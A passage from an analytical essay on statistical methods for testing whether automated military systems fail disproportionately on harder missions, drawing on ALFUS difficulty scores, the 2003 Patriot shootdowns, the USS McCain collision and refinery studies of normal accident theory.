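In *Autonomous Systems*, a theoretical account of how such machines work, Sifakis (2018) similarly distinguishes perception, the functions that interpret a machine's surroundings, from decision, the functions that choose goals and plan how to reach them. When a drone follows the wrong vehicle, investigators can tell which kind of function failed only if they have a log of what the drone had recognised when it acted.

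Leaving operator errors out of the definition of failure, on the grounds that the machine did what the operator told it to do, would hide the effects of over-trust, which may be worst on hard missions. The US Defense Department's rules for cybersecurity tests (2023) list operators, maintainers, training and support documents, alongside hardware and software, as things a realistic test may include.

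Many failures also have more than one cause. In the Patriot's F-18 shootdown, for example, a false missile track and an operator's mistake both played a part. If analysts have to choose one cause for each failure, their totals for "operator error" will depend on which causes they choose. It is better to record every contributing cause and count the mission once.

Defeat by the enemy matters most for the result. Suppose a drone flies 200 easy missions and 200 hard ones. On the easy missions, 10 drones fail for other reasons and the enemy shoots down 2. On the hard missions, 20 fail for other reasons and the enemy shoots down 60. There are at least three ways to calculate the failure rate:

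- If shootdowns count as failures, the rate goes from 6% to 40%, almost a sevenfold rise.
- If shootdowns count as missions without a failure, it goes from 5% to 10%, a twofold rise.
- If the analyst drops those missions altogether, it goes from 5% to 14%, nearly a threefold rise.

The twofold figure is too low, because a drone shot down early had no chance to fail later. The threefold figure is probably too high, because those drones had flown part of the way without failing. A better method, which statisticians call censoring, counts each drone's flying time until the enemy hit it. It works only if faulty and healthy drones are equally likely to be shot down, which may not be true, since a drone with a failing motor is an easier target.

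Sifakis would count failures caused by the enemy, because he considers a system trustworthy only if it behaves as expected despite attacks and misuse as well as design errors and hardware failures. But a count that includes shootdowns mostly measures how good the enemy's guns are, and those guns would hit a piloted aircraft too. Leaving out everything the enemy causes is worse, because it removes most of the failures that the statement about opponents is about.

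A reasonable compromise is to separate destruction from deception and interference. If failure means behaviour the operator didn't intend, then a drone that follows a false GPS signal has failed, but one that flies as planned until a missile hits it has not. Analysts could publish results both with and without shootdowns. They also need a category for unknown causes, because nobody can inspect the wreck of a drone that disappears over enemy territory. The share of unexplained losses will therefore probably be largest on the hardest missions.

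*Development of a Structured Approach for Establishing Mission Engineering Requirements* (Fazzini and Herber, 2026) suggests writing a statement of success when a mission has no numerical requirement. In its example, air support for ground troops succeeds if it arrives within the commander's decision window, has the intended effect and doesn't create unacceptable risk to civilians or friendly troops. By this definition, an aircraft that hits its target too late has failed. But people still have to decide what risk is "unacceptable", and if they judge more leniently when conditions are bad, failures will appear to rise more slowly than they do.

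With several machines, the analyst must also choose whether to count failed machines or failed missions. Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues (2026) planned routes for a fleet of drones that had to cover a whole area despite threats, in *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems*. Overlapping routes made mission success more likely than planning for efficiency alone, and letting the fleet adapt during the mission made it more likely still. As threats increase, a fleet like this can lose more drones but complete nearly as many missions.

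### Hours, missions or decisions

The choice of exposure unit can even reverse the result. In this invented example, the hard missions last longer and require the drone to classify many more objects:

| | 100 easy missions | 100 hard missions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 5 | 20 | |
| Hours flown | 200 | 600 | |
| Objects classified | 500 | 6,000 | |
| **Failures per 100 missions** | 5 | 20 | Four times as high |
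| **Failures per 100 hours** | 2.5 | 3.3 | A third higher |
| **Failures per 1,000 objects** | 10 | 3.3 | Two-thirds lower |

All three rates are correct. A commander deciding whether to send the drone needs the rate per mission, because he is putting a whole mission at risk. An engineer who wants to know whether hard conditions wear out motors needs the rate per hour, since longer flights give motors more time to fail and would otherwise look harsher. Someone checking the recognition software needs the rate per object, counting only failures in which the drone misidentified something, and not, for example, a burnt-out motor.

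Using one rate as a substitute for another is risky. The think tank CNAS (2025) notes that technical measures of a component's or system's performance may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations. A drone that mislabels one object in a thousand might mislabel a tree, which does no harm, or a bus that its operator told it to avoid.

Exposure should also include only the time when the automated function was active. If a pilot takes over whenever the weather turns bad, the hours he flies by hand provide no evidence of how well the software handles bad weather.

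### How ALFUS scores difficulty

ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, is a detailed scheme for scoring difficulty. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, published it for the US standards institute NIST after 17 workshops with government laboratories, developers and military users. It has three axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
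|---|---|
| Mission complexity | Tight limits on time and precision; many subtasks and decisions; cooperation with other units; scarce power, bandwidth or ammunition; rules of engagement; adversaries; uncertain information |
| Environmental complexity | Radio interference; lack of GPS or markers; moving obstacles; bad weather or light; rough terrain; buildings and tunnels; chemical or radiological hazards; enemy fire and decoys |
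| Human independence | People intervene for less of the mission, write less of the plan, and give broad goals instead of steering commands |

Huang and colleagues use a washing machine to explain why they need all three. It runs a whole cycle without help, but it isn't highly autonomous, because its task and surroundings are simple.

They also propose a general measure for the environment, which is the number of moves a robot could make divided by the number that would serve its task. The ratio is 1 on a flat, empty field, where every move works, and infinite where no move works. It doesn't capture how hard a correct move is to carry out, so they add a rating for this. For example, they would rate a bridge only 5% wider than the vehicle as "highly restrictive". They don't define a scale for the ratio itself.

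To score a mission, an analyst divides it into subtasks, scores the smallest ones on each relevant metric, and averages the scores upwards. Huang and colleagues give the example of a scouting mission in which a vehicle has to move to a standoff position, a place from which it can observe at a distance. This subtask scores 6 on a metric with a weight of 1 and 8 on a metric with a weight of 1.2:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

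This calculation divides by the number of metrics, whereas a true weighted average would divide by the total weight of 2.2 and give 7.1. It can also produce a score above the maximum. If the maximum were 10, two scores of 10 would produce an 11 with these weights. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the weights should add up to a fixed number, and for now they allow only weights of 0 and 1.

An appendix describes a simpler version, which scores each of the three axes from 0 to 3 and adds the scores to give a level from 0 to 9. Level 10 is separate and represents the ultimate goal for autonomy. Cunnington, White and de Mel (2019), in *Synthetic Ground Truth Generation for Evaluating Generative Policy Models*, used this version to create artificial data about military missions. With four possible scores on each axis, they had 64 combinations.

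### One drone mission at three levels

Using the simpler version, an analyst might score the search for the truck like this:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One drone flies a set route and photographs the truck where it is known to park | One drone searches a valley and changes its route when it finds tracks | Four drones divide up a city, share sightings and follow the truck |
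| **Mission complexity** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Surroundings | Flat, empty ground in clear daylight | Farmland with some traffic and wind | Crowded streets with smoke, jamming and decoy trucks |
| **Environmental complexity** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Operator's role | Approves decisions | Approves decisions | Approves decisions |
| **Human independence** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The total is not a good measure of difficulty because it falls when people do more of the work. If people flew all four drones over the city by remote control, the search would be just as hard, but human independence would fall to 0 and the total to 6, the same as for one semi-autonomous drone over farmland. Huang and colleagues report that their group generally thought a single number oversimplifies. Anyone studying failures should keep the mission and environment scores separate and treat human independence as a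 description of how people control the machine.

Scoring the task and the environment separately doesn't help if both scores always rise together. If the drones failed most often in the city, nobody could tell from these three missions whether the teamwork or the jamming caused the failures. The analyst would also need records of one drone flying a set route over the city and of four drones working together over farmland.

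### Problems with the scores

The steps between scores may not be the same size. Suppose the failure rates at environmental scores of 1, 2 and 3 are 5%, 10% and 20%. Failures then seem to grow faster than difficulty. But if the hardest environment were scored 4 instead of 3, the same results would lie on a straight line. ALFUS provides no way to decide which score is right, and Huang and colleagues say that the steps between levels of autonomy don't have to be equal either.

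"Faster than difficulty" has no fixed meaning on a scale like this. Analysts can still use the scores to show that failures rise from easy to hard missions, and to compare missions at the same level, such as those scored 3 with and without jamming. To test whether the rise is disproportionate, they need quantities with real units, such as number of steps, wind speed or jamming signal strength.

Weighting the factors causes a similar problem. Cunnington and colleagues reproduce a table in which jungle has short detection ranges and normal communications, while mountains have medium detection ranges and poorer communications. Which terrain is harder therefore depends on how much weight an analyst gives to detection relative to communications.

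Averages also hide single conditions, or combinations of them, that can decide whether a mission succeeds. One impossible requirement can rule out a mission that is otherwise easy. Huang and colleagues suggest using the lowest or highest score instead of the average in some cases. They also point out that a light vehicle may cross clay easily until heavy rain makes the clay almost impassable. Adding separate scores for soil and weather would miss this interaction.

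The same conditions can be hard for one machine and easy for another. A large ground vehicle can cross a ditch that would stop a small one, but can't use a narrow bridge. A score based on one vehicle's abilities may therefore rank environments wrongly for another. ALFUS also excludes missiles, rockets and artillery, so anyone applying it to guided weapons would have to adapt it.

Huang and colleagues list adversaries among the things that make a mission complex, but put jamming, enemy fire and decoys under the environment, so an analyst could easily count the same jammer twice. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), on how the US Army commands troops and machines together, groups the enemy with terrain, weather and civilians as part of the environment. Neither arrangement works for testing whether opponents make failures rise more steeply. That test requires comparing missions with and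 without an opponent that are otherwise equally difficult, so the opponent needs a separate scale.

*Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) could supply part of a difficulty score. It rates attacks on drones as high, medium or low for how hard they are to detect, how much skill they require and how much they affect the mission. The first two ratings would be useful, but the score can't include the effect on the mission, because that is part of what a study of failures is meant to explain.

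### Scoring difficulty without looking at failures

If analysts call conditions hard because systems failed in them, failures will rise with difficulty by definition. NIST's group first called its second axis "Environmental Difficulty", but changed the name because members considered it too subjective. Analysts could still make the same mistake under the new name. Huang and colleagues suggest that risk grows with the gap between the capability a mission requires and the capability the machine has. Researchers can test this if they measure the machine's capability beforehand, but the test becomes circular if they infer it from earlier failures.

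*Smart Commander* (2026), a simulation study of managing an aircraft fleet, represents harsher environments by reducing the average number of flight hours between failures. This deliberately circular definition is a sensible way to test whether the management software copes when more aircraft break down, but it can't provide evidence that harsh environments cause breakdowns.

One way to avoid the problem is to measure the surroundings directly. *E-Navi* (2025) calculates a complexity index from the direction and distance of obstacles around a drone, giving more weight to those that are close or straight ahead. The index uses no record of past crashes. It covers only obstacles, though, so an area with heavy jamming but no obstacles would be rated as simple.

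Difficulty can also be defined by how much effort a situation would take for a person. *DEV* (2025), on automated driving, defines the complexity of an environment as the share of a driver's mental, perceptual and physical resources that it would use up. Counting objects isn't enough to measure this complexity, because one pedestrian approaching a crossing may add more of it than a group chatting on the pavement. This definition is also independent of the machine's failures, but it describes what people find hard. Darkness, for example, is difficult for a driver but may make little difference to a laser sensor. *DEV* leaves open how to calculate the complexity index accurately.

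Counting steps is more objective, but the count depends on how finely someone divides the task. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), a study of software agents, bases a task's complexity on the smaller steps it contains. The measure ordered the steps as intended in 82.6% of the sampled pairs the researchers checked. The study defines an agent's autonomy level as the highest complexity at which its success rate exceeds a chosen threshold. A commander might find a similar limit useful for a drone, but it would not show whether failures rise gradually or suddenly once tasks exceed it.

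Fazzini and Herber propose a more elaborate score for early aircraft design, the mission complexity factor. Experts rate a mission's constraints, operational complexity, uncertainty and consequences of failure from 1 to 5, and combine the ratings into an inherent difficulty score, D. A second score, which can be written as T, is high when the mission depends on technologies that are immature, poorly tested or closely tied to others. The result is:

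Mission complexity factor = 100 × [λD + (1 − λ)T]

The analyst chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much inherent difficulty counts. That choice can change which mission is harder. Suppose mission A has D = 0.4 and T = 0.2, and mission B has D = 0.3 and T = 0.5. B is harder when λ is 0.5 (40 to 30), but A is harder when λ is 0.8 (36 to 34).

A bigger problem for studying failures is that the score includes the consequences of failure. A drone taking the same photograph near a school and over an empty field is doing the same job, but the mission near the school would score higher because a crash there would be worse. The technology score also mixes the machine's own weaknesses into the difficulty of the mission. A designer deciding where to spend money may want all of this in one number, but a researcher would have to separate the parts. Fazzini and Herber's requirement that experts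 state their evidence and confidence for each rating would be worth keeping.

Sifakis separates the machine from its mission more clearly. He lists five sources of what he calls autonomic complexity: ambiguous sensor data, limited ability to observe or control the surroundings, competing goals, difficult planning, and uncertainty that forces the machine to adapt. A self-driving car faces all five, while a chess robot faces only the problems of goals and planning, because it can see the whole board and the rules don't change. Sifakis treats the system's design and its physical implementation as two further kinds of complexity. A fleet of drones that make their own decisions could therefore have a more complex design than a centrally controlled fleet on the same mission.

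His scheme has no numerical scale, but it could help connect conditions with causes of failure. Smoke should mainly produce wrong perceptions, and conflicting orders wrong decisions. If smoke increased every kind of failure equally, something else about those missions might be responsible. Like ALFUS, however, his scheme has no separate category for the enemy. He lists attacks alongside equipment failures and sudden changes in load as sources of uncertainty.

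NIST later moved in a similar direction. *Performance Measures Framework for Unmanned Systems (PerMFUS)* (Huang, Messina and Jacoff, 2010) attributes performance to the mission, the environment and the machine's own capabilities. This suits a study of failures better because it considers the machine's capabilities instead of its independence from humans.

Whichever scheme analysts use, they should set the scores before the missions or have someone who doesn't know the results assign them. Designers do something similar when they compare aircraft in simulation. *A Mission Engineering Framework for Uncrewed Aerial Vehicle Design in GNSS-Denied Environments* (2026), on drones that must work without satellite navigation, defines the mission's outcomes, the behaviour of its targets and its geographic limits before evaluating candidate designs.

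### Four ways to measure a rise

Even with perfect data, "faster" can mean several things. Take the earlier example of missions made up of independent steps that each succeed 98% of the time. Suppose that this is the rate in calm conditions and that it drops to 95% in contested ones. The failure rates are:

| | Calm | Contested |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 18% | 40% |
| 50 steps | 64% | 92% |

Whether failures rise faster in contested conditions depends on how we compare the two columns:

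| Rise from 10 to 50 steps | Calm | Contested | Where the rise is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 45 | 52 | Contested |
| Ratio of failure rates | 3.5 | 2.3 | Calm |
| Ratio of failures per success | 7.8 | 18 | Contested |
| Ratio of cumulative hazards | 5 | 5 | Neither |

The ratio of failure rates is smaller in contested conditions because the rate starts at 40%, closer to its limit of 100%. Cumulative hazard, the total risk that builds up over the mission, has no such limit:

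H = −ln P(success)

Each step adds about 0.020 to H in calm conditions and 0.051 in contested ones, so fifty steps carry five times the hazard of ten in both. Contested conditions make each step more dangerous, but the total hazard still grows in proportion to the number of steps.

The right measure depends on the decision. A commander planning 100 missions needs the difference in percentage points, which is the number of extra failures to expect. In this example, the enemy causes 22 extra failures per 100 short missions and 29 per 100 long ones. An officer ordering drones needs to know how many attempts each success will take. As missions get longer, this number rises from 1.2 to 2.7 in calm conditions and from 1.7 to 13 in contested conditions.

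Ratios are more useful for rare disasters, such as attacks on friendly troops. A rise from 1 in 10,000 missions to 5 in 10,000 is only 0.04 percentage points, but it is a fivefold increase in something armies try very hard to prevent. When failures are this rare, the three ratios in the table are nearly the same, so the choice between them hardly matters.

Cumulative hazard is the best measure for testing whether failures grow disproportionately with the number of steps. If hazard rises in proportion to the steps, longer missions fail more often only because they contain more steps. If it rises faster, the average hazard per step is increasing too. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time until the enemy works out the drone's habits after the first 10 steps, and each later step succeeds only 90% of the time. Going from 10 steps to 50 would then raise the hazard about ninefold instead of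 fivefold.

The results also depend on the range of mission lengths studied. If we extend the original example from 50 steps to 100, the failure rate rises by 23 percentage points in calm conditions but by only 7 in contested ones, because almost every contested mission was already failing at 50 steps. Studies of short and long missions could thus reach opposite conclusions about the enemy's effect in percentage points. Researchers should therefore publish the failures and exposure for every combination of conditions, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

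### The same mission with a person in control

A steep rise in an automated system's failures doesn't by itself show that automation is to blame, because the conditions may be hard for human operators too. Suppose an automated drone fails on 10% of easy missions and 40% of hard ones. If a remote pilot flying the same type of drone fails on 15% and 60%, both fail four times as often on hard missions, and the automated drone does better on both. If the pilot instead fails on 15% and 20%, the automated drone's failure rate rises much more steeply with difficulty, and the commander should give the hard missions to the pilot.

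Researchers could use the human independence axis of ALFUS to vary how much people control, starting with remote control, while keeping the mission and environment the same. They would need the same kind of drone, route, weather and opposition each time. They should also assign the level of human control at random for each mission, since commanders may otherwise give the hardest missions to whichever level they trust more.

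People and machines may divide a task into different steps. Members of the ALFUS group disagreed about whether a mission's complexity therefore depends on who carries it out. To compare the two fairly, researchers can define the mission by its result, such as finding a truck within an hour, and let the pilot or software choose the method.

The comparison also depends on whether it includes failures caused by the enemy. Suppose jamming causes 45 of the remotely piloted drone's 60 failures per 100 hard missions, but only 10 of the automated drone's 40. The automated drone then fails less often if jamming is included (40 failures to 60), but more often if it is excluded (30 to 15). An engineer looking for software faults might reasonably exclude jamming, but a commander choosing between the two for a real battle has to include it, because the enemy will jam whichever one he sends.

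## Using accident and incident records

Armed forces investigate their worst accidents in great detail, so people often turn first to accident reports to learn why automated systems fail. The reports can explain very well how one failure happened, but they are much worse at showing whether failures are more frequent on hard missions, because they don't cover missions that went well.

### Building a dataset from accident reports

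A serious accident may produce several accounts, such as a military board of inquiry, a review by a civilian safety agency, testimony to a legislature, and interviews with the people involved. These can differ even on simple facts. Scharre dates the Patriot's shootdown of a British Tornado to 24 March 2003, while Ding's *Machine Failing* gives 23 March. A one-day difference doesn't affect the analysis, but other discrepancies can, so an analyst should record which source supports each entry and note any conflicts.

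The analyst then needs rules for turning a narrative into data. Each record should show the causes, the difficulty scores, the level of human control, the enemy's actions and whether anyone knew about the fault beforehand. The last item separates known faults that nobody fixed from faults that nobody could have foreseen.

Two people should code each report independently and publish how often they agreed. Whoever scores difficulty should see only the pages that describe conditions before the accident, so that the outcome doesn't influence the scores.

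The dataset also needs a comparison group of similar missions in which nothing went wrong. If 15 of a drone's 20 failures happened in bad weather, but so did three-quarters of all its missions, the drone failed at the same rate in bad weather as in other weather. Ideally the analyst would compare the failures with every mission the drone flew. If the mission logs are too numerous or too sensitive for that, the analyst can use a random sample of successful missions, scored in the same way as the failures. Epidemiologists use this method to study rare diseases and call it a case-control study.

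Suppose the sample contains 60 successful missions:

| | Failed missions | Sampled successful missions |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad weather** | 15 | 20 |
| **Good weather** | 5 | 40 |

The number of failures per success is then six times as high in bad weather as in good:

(15 / 20) / (5 / 40) = 6

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 19. This method can't give the failure rate itself, because the analyst chose how many successes to sample. The comparison is also misleading if the successful missions differ from the failed ones in other ways, such as having more experienced crews.

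### The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003

US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns, later described them in the CNAS report *Patriot Wars*. His account and Scharre's agree on most of the sequence of events.

In the first incident, a Patriot battery's software classified a Tornado aircraft as an anti-radar missile, a type of target the battery had permission to engage in self-defence. The system for identifying friendly aircraft didn't correct the mistake. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The operator accepted the classification, and the battery fired a missile that killed the Tornado's two crew members.

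Commanders then tried to prevent a repeat by putting the launchers on standby, so that a battery couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks they wanted a second look at each target. But the new procedure contributed to the shootdown of the US Navy F-18 on 2 April, which killed the pilot. When the false missile track appeared, the tactical director at battalion level, who supervised several batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He only meant for them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

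According to Hawley, the missile hit the F-18 because it switched on its own seeker as it approached the supposed target, found no ballistic missile, and locked on to the nearby aircraft. Scharre treats this as possible but unproven.

The two accounts also differ on how much control the operator of the battery that shot down the Tornado had. Scharre puts the battery in a semi-autonomous mode, in which it needed human approval to fire. Hawley implies that it was in automatic mode, since he writes that the standby order allowed batteries to remain in that mode. The operator therefore either approved a bad shot, if Scharre is right, or failed to stop one, if Hawley is. A study comparing the two modes would have only two cases, and the classification of this one would depend on which account it followed.

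### Eleven engagements or 41,000 flights

Patriot batteries made 11 engagements during the invasion, and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or individual flights. The same two shootdowns therefore give very different rates:

| Exposure | Shootdown rate | 95% confidence interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Patriot engagements | 18% | About 2% to 52% | When a Patriot engages something, how often is it a friendly aircraft? |
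| 41,000 coalition sorties | About 5 per 100,000 | About 0.6 to 18 per 100,000 | How likely is a flight to end with a Patriot shooting it down? |

The 18% rate, which Army investigators called unacceptable, depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired another 100 missiles and the batteries had engaged them all without hitting another friendly aircraft, the rate would have fallen below 2%, even though the Patriot would have been no better at telling aircraft from missiles.

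The rate per sortie probably understates the risk from Patriots, because many of those flights never came near one. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force also barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence, and Hawley reports no further launches. Later flights therefore faced hardly any risk from Patriots, whatever the quality of the software. If only half of the 41,000 sorties took place before the change, the rate for the earlier flights would be about 10 per 100,000.

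The best denominator for the recognition software's error rate is the number of times a Patriot observed a friendly aircraft, but nobody seems to have an exact count. A Defense Science Board task force that reviewed the system for the Pentagon noted that, with about 60 batteries in the field, there were millions of possible observations. If there were two million, the two shootdowns would amount to one per million. A system that misidentifies friendly aircraft this rarely can still kill friendly pilots within two weeks.

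Ding gives a third figure of 3 friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%. His count includes a case in which a Patriot's radar locked on to a US F-16 but the Patriot didn't fire, and the F-16's pilot responded by destroying the battery with a missile. An unwanted lock-on can reasonably be counted as a failure, but then all the others should count too, and one pilot complained that Patriots regularly locked on to friendly aircraft. Including only the lock-on that ended in an explosion makes the rate hard to interpret.

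### What the shootdowns show about complexity

The 18% and 5 per 100,000 figures can't show whether failures rise with difficulty, because they don't separate hard conditions from easy ones. The sequence of events in each shootdown is more informative. Scharre presents the shootdowns as normal accidents, and several things did have to go wrong together. The Tornado would probably have survived if the software, the identification system or the operator had performed properly. The F-18 shootdown required a false track, a misunderstood order, the automatic mode and an aircraft in the wrong place.

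Patriot radars that stood close together and followed the same aircraft could also produce false missile tracks, a fault that a single battery on a test range might never have shown. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an earlier American system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there is more clutter and a greater risk of confusing one object with another. This fits the idea that software designed for simple surroundings fails more in complicated ones, but Safeguard was in service only briefly and has no combat record to compare with Patriot's.

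Other evidence suggests the accident was foreseeable, which makes complexity a less convincing explanation. The identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Testers had also discovered that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radar missiles, but operators' training left this out. In 1992, eleven years before the accident, Hawley had written a paper warning the Army about relying on automated air defence. A technical specialist on the later investigation told him he had predicted everything that went wrong.

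The shootdowns also don't show what happens when an enemy uses jamming or deception, since neither account suggests that Iraq jammed or deceived the batteries. They do offer some evidence about time pressure, because Iraqi missiles gave the crews a reason to decide quickly.

To test the claim, an analyst would need to know how many friendly aircraft each battery tracked, how close other radars were, and how often the software misclassified an aircraft, including when nobody fired. If the software misclassified a larger share of aircraft at batteries close to other radars, that would be much better evidence than the shootdowns. Hawley thinks specialists in his own field, human factors, are very good at predicting what kinds of mistakes people will make with a machine, but very weak at predicting how many they will make or when.

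### Software that operators see too late

Ding blames the waterfall model, the fixed sequence in which contractors traditionally build military software. By the time operators try the software, many safety decisions are already settled. He cites a study of military aviation accidents that estimated that 70 to 90% of safety decisions are made in the concept stage.

Even when late tests reveal a problem, the program has too little time or money left to fix it.

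He tested this explanation against the alternatives by process tracing, working out what evidence each explanation predicts and then looking for it in the history of each case. If complexity caused an accident, the trigger should be a new and unexpected interaction. If the organisation running the system caused it, there should be mistakes that better training or habits would have prevented. If the development process caused it, there should be a predictable problem that users could have pointed out earlier. He gave special weight to evidence that fitted only one explanation. His sources were declassified documents, the archive of a long-running forum on computer risks, and interviews with contractors and officials.

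The three accidents made the test harder for his theory because other writers had already used them as examples of complexity or poor training. In the USS Vincennes case, the crew reported that an Iranian airliner was descending when it was climbing. The ship's Aegis display showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so controllers had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of the system, had argued for an indicator in the 1970s, but his managers turned him down. Some of their objections were reasonable, including the lack of screen space, but Jaffe recalled that the Navy's only input on the written requirements was one meeting of a few hours.

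The system's complexity is another possible explanation for the same mistake. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one, 4474, for a US aircraft that was landing on a carrier. If the crew then asked for the altitude of track 4474, they would have received the altitude of the US aircraft, which really was descending. Some writers call this a freak occurrence, but Ding argues that designers should have foreseen the danger of changing track numbers automatically, and that Aegis should at least have alerted the operator to the change.

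That reply can be criticized as hindsight, since almost any strange interaction looks predictable once someone has described it. Warnings from before an accident are better evidence that it was predictable. Congress's audit office had finished its interviews on weapons testing months before the Vincennes fired, and it reported that Aegis crews could work out the direction, timing and type of the threats they would face in tests. The Patriot's identification problems were also known in advance. But Ding accepts that the false tracks behind the F-18 shootdown fit the complexity explanation fairly well.

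### The USS John S. McCain

The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC on 21 August 2017 while following a route through one of the world's busiest waterways. The task was nominally simple, and no enemy was involved. About an hour before the collision, the commanding officer switched the navigation system to a backup mode. This mode let crew members at different stations take control of steering, and they became confused about which station controlled the thrust of each propeller. The ship turned sharply to port, into the tanker's path.

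The US National Transportation Safety Board, a civilian agency, concluded that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. It also found that the sailors on bridge watch were acutely fatigued. Other investigators found that the crew hadn't had enough training on the system. The commander had become used to the backup mode, partly because he couldn't understand some of the automated functions, but that mode removed some built-in safeguards.

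Operators already knew the controls caused trouble. They told Navy investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and that they ignored fault warnings because the display was hard to interpret. When the Navy surveyed its crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The Navy hadn't consulted its own human factors specialists when it modernised the system. This is good evidence for Ding's theory, because the system's complexity doesn't explain that omission.

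An analyst who counts only the hours when automated functions are fully on might leave out the McCain collision, because the commander had selected a backup mode. But he chose that mode because the automation confused him. A better dataset would record the mode separately, so that analysts could compare the McCain with other ships that used the same navigation system in the same waters. If most of those ships used the normal mode and had fewer close calls, the backup mode would be a more likely cause than the traffic.

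### How far Ding's argument goes

The fourth case is the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The operation needed 2,627 flights, more than the planning tool could handle. The tool began to have trouble loading, and developers working with its users made several fixes within 12 hours. The case is useful because the task got harder without causing an accident.

The evacuation is still a weak comparison for a missile battery. It lasted 17 days, and a scheduling error might have left a plane without a tanker to refuel it, which is serious but doesn't involve firing at anything. Ding cautions that one mission doesn't prove years of safety. All four cases are American, and none is a waterfall-built system that avoided accidents. The waterfall model was the normal way to build military software, so it probably produced many safe systems too. Without them, the comparison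 can't show how much the waterfall model raises the failure rate.

Late operator input and difficult missions may also combine to cause failures. The missing altitude indicator was dangerous in combat, when the controller had only minutes to decide about an approaching aircraft, but it would have been a nuisance on a quiet day, when there was time to compare two readings. A bad display can therefore make failures rise more steeply with difficulty, as the claim predicts. In that case, the best remedy may be to improve the display rather than avoid hard missions.

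The development process can also make a system complex. If it does, comparing only equally complex systems would hide part of the harm the process causes. Researchers should report the relation between the development process and failures both with and without adjusting for complexity.

### A direct test on refineries

Frederick Wolf tested Perrow's theory on a class of industrial sites in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). Very few researchers had tested the theory since Perrow published it in 1984. Refineries suit such a test because there are many of them, and they do similar work but differ greatly in complexity.

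Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* summarises how Wolf, in a 2000 publication, measured the complexity of refineries. Wolf modelled each refinery as a network of processing units, the pipes between them, and the points where pipes meet and operators monitor flow, pressure and temperature. He combined the numbers from this model with knowledge of the refining process to create an index of complexity, which represented the maximum number of states a refinery could be in. Refineries that were both complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases of hazardous material, fires and explosions.

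This result supports Perrow much better than a few famous accidents could, because it comes from comparing sites with many accidents to sites with fewer. The index is based on a refinery's layout and processes, so an accident doesn't by itself raise a site's complexity score.

Even so, a positive result doesn't mean accidents grow faster than complexity. Ten valves that can each be open or closed have 1,024 possible combinations, and 20 valves have more than a million. If a site with 20 valves had twice as many accidents as a site with 10, accidents would rise in proportion to the number of valves but far more slowly than the number of combinations.

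Money may also affect how often accidents happen. In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) found a statistically significant relationship between the resources available to a refinery and its accidental releases (p = 0.01), using data on 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. He suggested that tight coupling can result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. A military equivalent would be a unit with so few trained operators that nobody is free to check a doubtful track.

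A military version of the refinery study would need:

- **Many comparable units.** Dozens of batteries or ships using the same system would be better than one Patriot, one destroyer and one drone.
- **A measure of complexity that ignores past failures.** Analysts could calculate it from design documents, deployment plans and the number of other radars or aircraft nearby.
- **A fixed rule for reporting failures.** Units might have to log every friendly aircraft that the software classified as hostile, whether or not anyone fired.
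- **Exposure for every unit.** This could be the number of aircraft tracked or the hours spent in automatic mode.
- **Information about crews and resources.** Otherwise, an analyst might blame complexity for the effects of poor training or staff shortages.

A study that compares units would test Perrow's theory about complex machines. To test whether the same machine fails more on hard missions, researchers would have to compare missions instead and record the enemy's actions separately. Refineries offer no model for recording enemy actions, because they don't operate against an enemy.

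Sammarco also tried to measure complexity in a way that applies beyond refineries. He used diagrams of how a computer system's inputs affect its outputs and calculated 15 measures from them. One was the number of independent paths through a diagram, which is one for a simple chain and five for a branching example he gives. He then had 32 people operate a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting control system. They found the complex version less predictable and harder to observe and use, and five of the 15 measures correlated with their ratings. Engineers could apply such measures to a weapon before building it. But the experiment measured people's impressions, so it doesn't show that systems with higher scores have more accidents.

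### What distorts the records

Uneven reporting can make failures seem to rise with mission difficulty when they don't. Suppose a drone fails on 10% of both easy and hard missions. If the units flying it report 30% of failures on easy missions but 90% on hard ones, which headquarters watches more closely, the recorded failure rates will be 3% and 9%. Uneven reporting can also hide a real rise, such as when crews in battle have no time for paperwork. If the true rates are 5% on easy missions and 20% on hard ones, and crews report 80% of failures on easy missions but only 20% on hard ones, both recorded rates will be 4%.

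Civilian records have the same weakness. Sammarco cites 11 computer-related mining incidents that the US mine safety agency reported from 1995 to 2001, compared with 71 in Australia. Australian mines may have used more automation, had less reliable machines or been more willing to report problems, but we can't tell which from the two counts.

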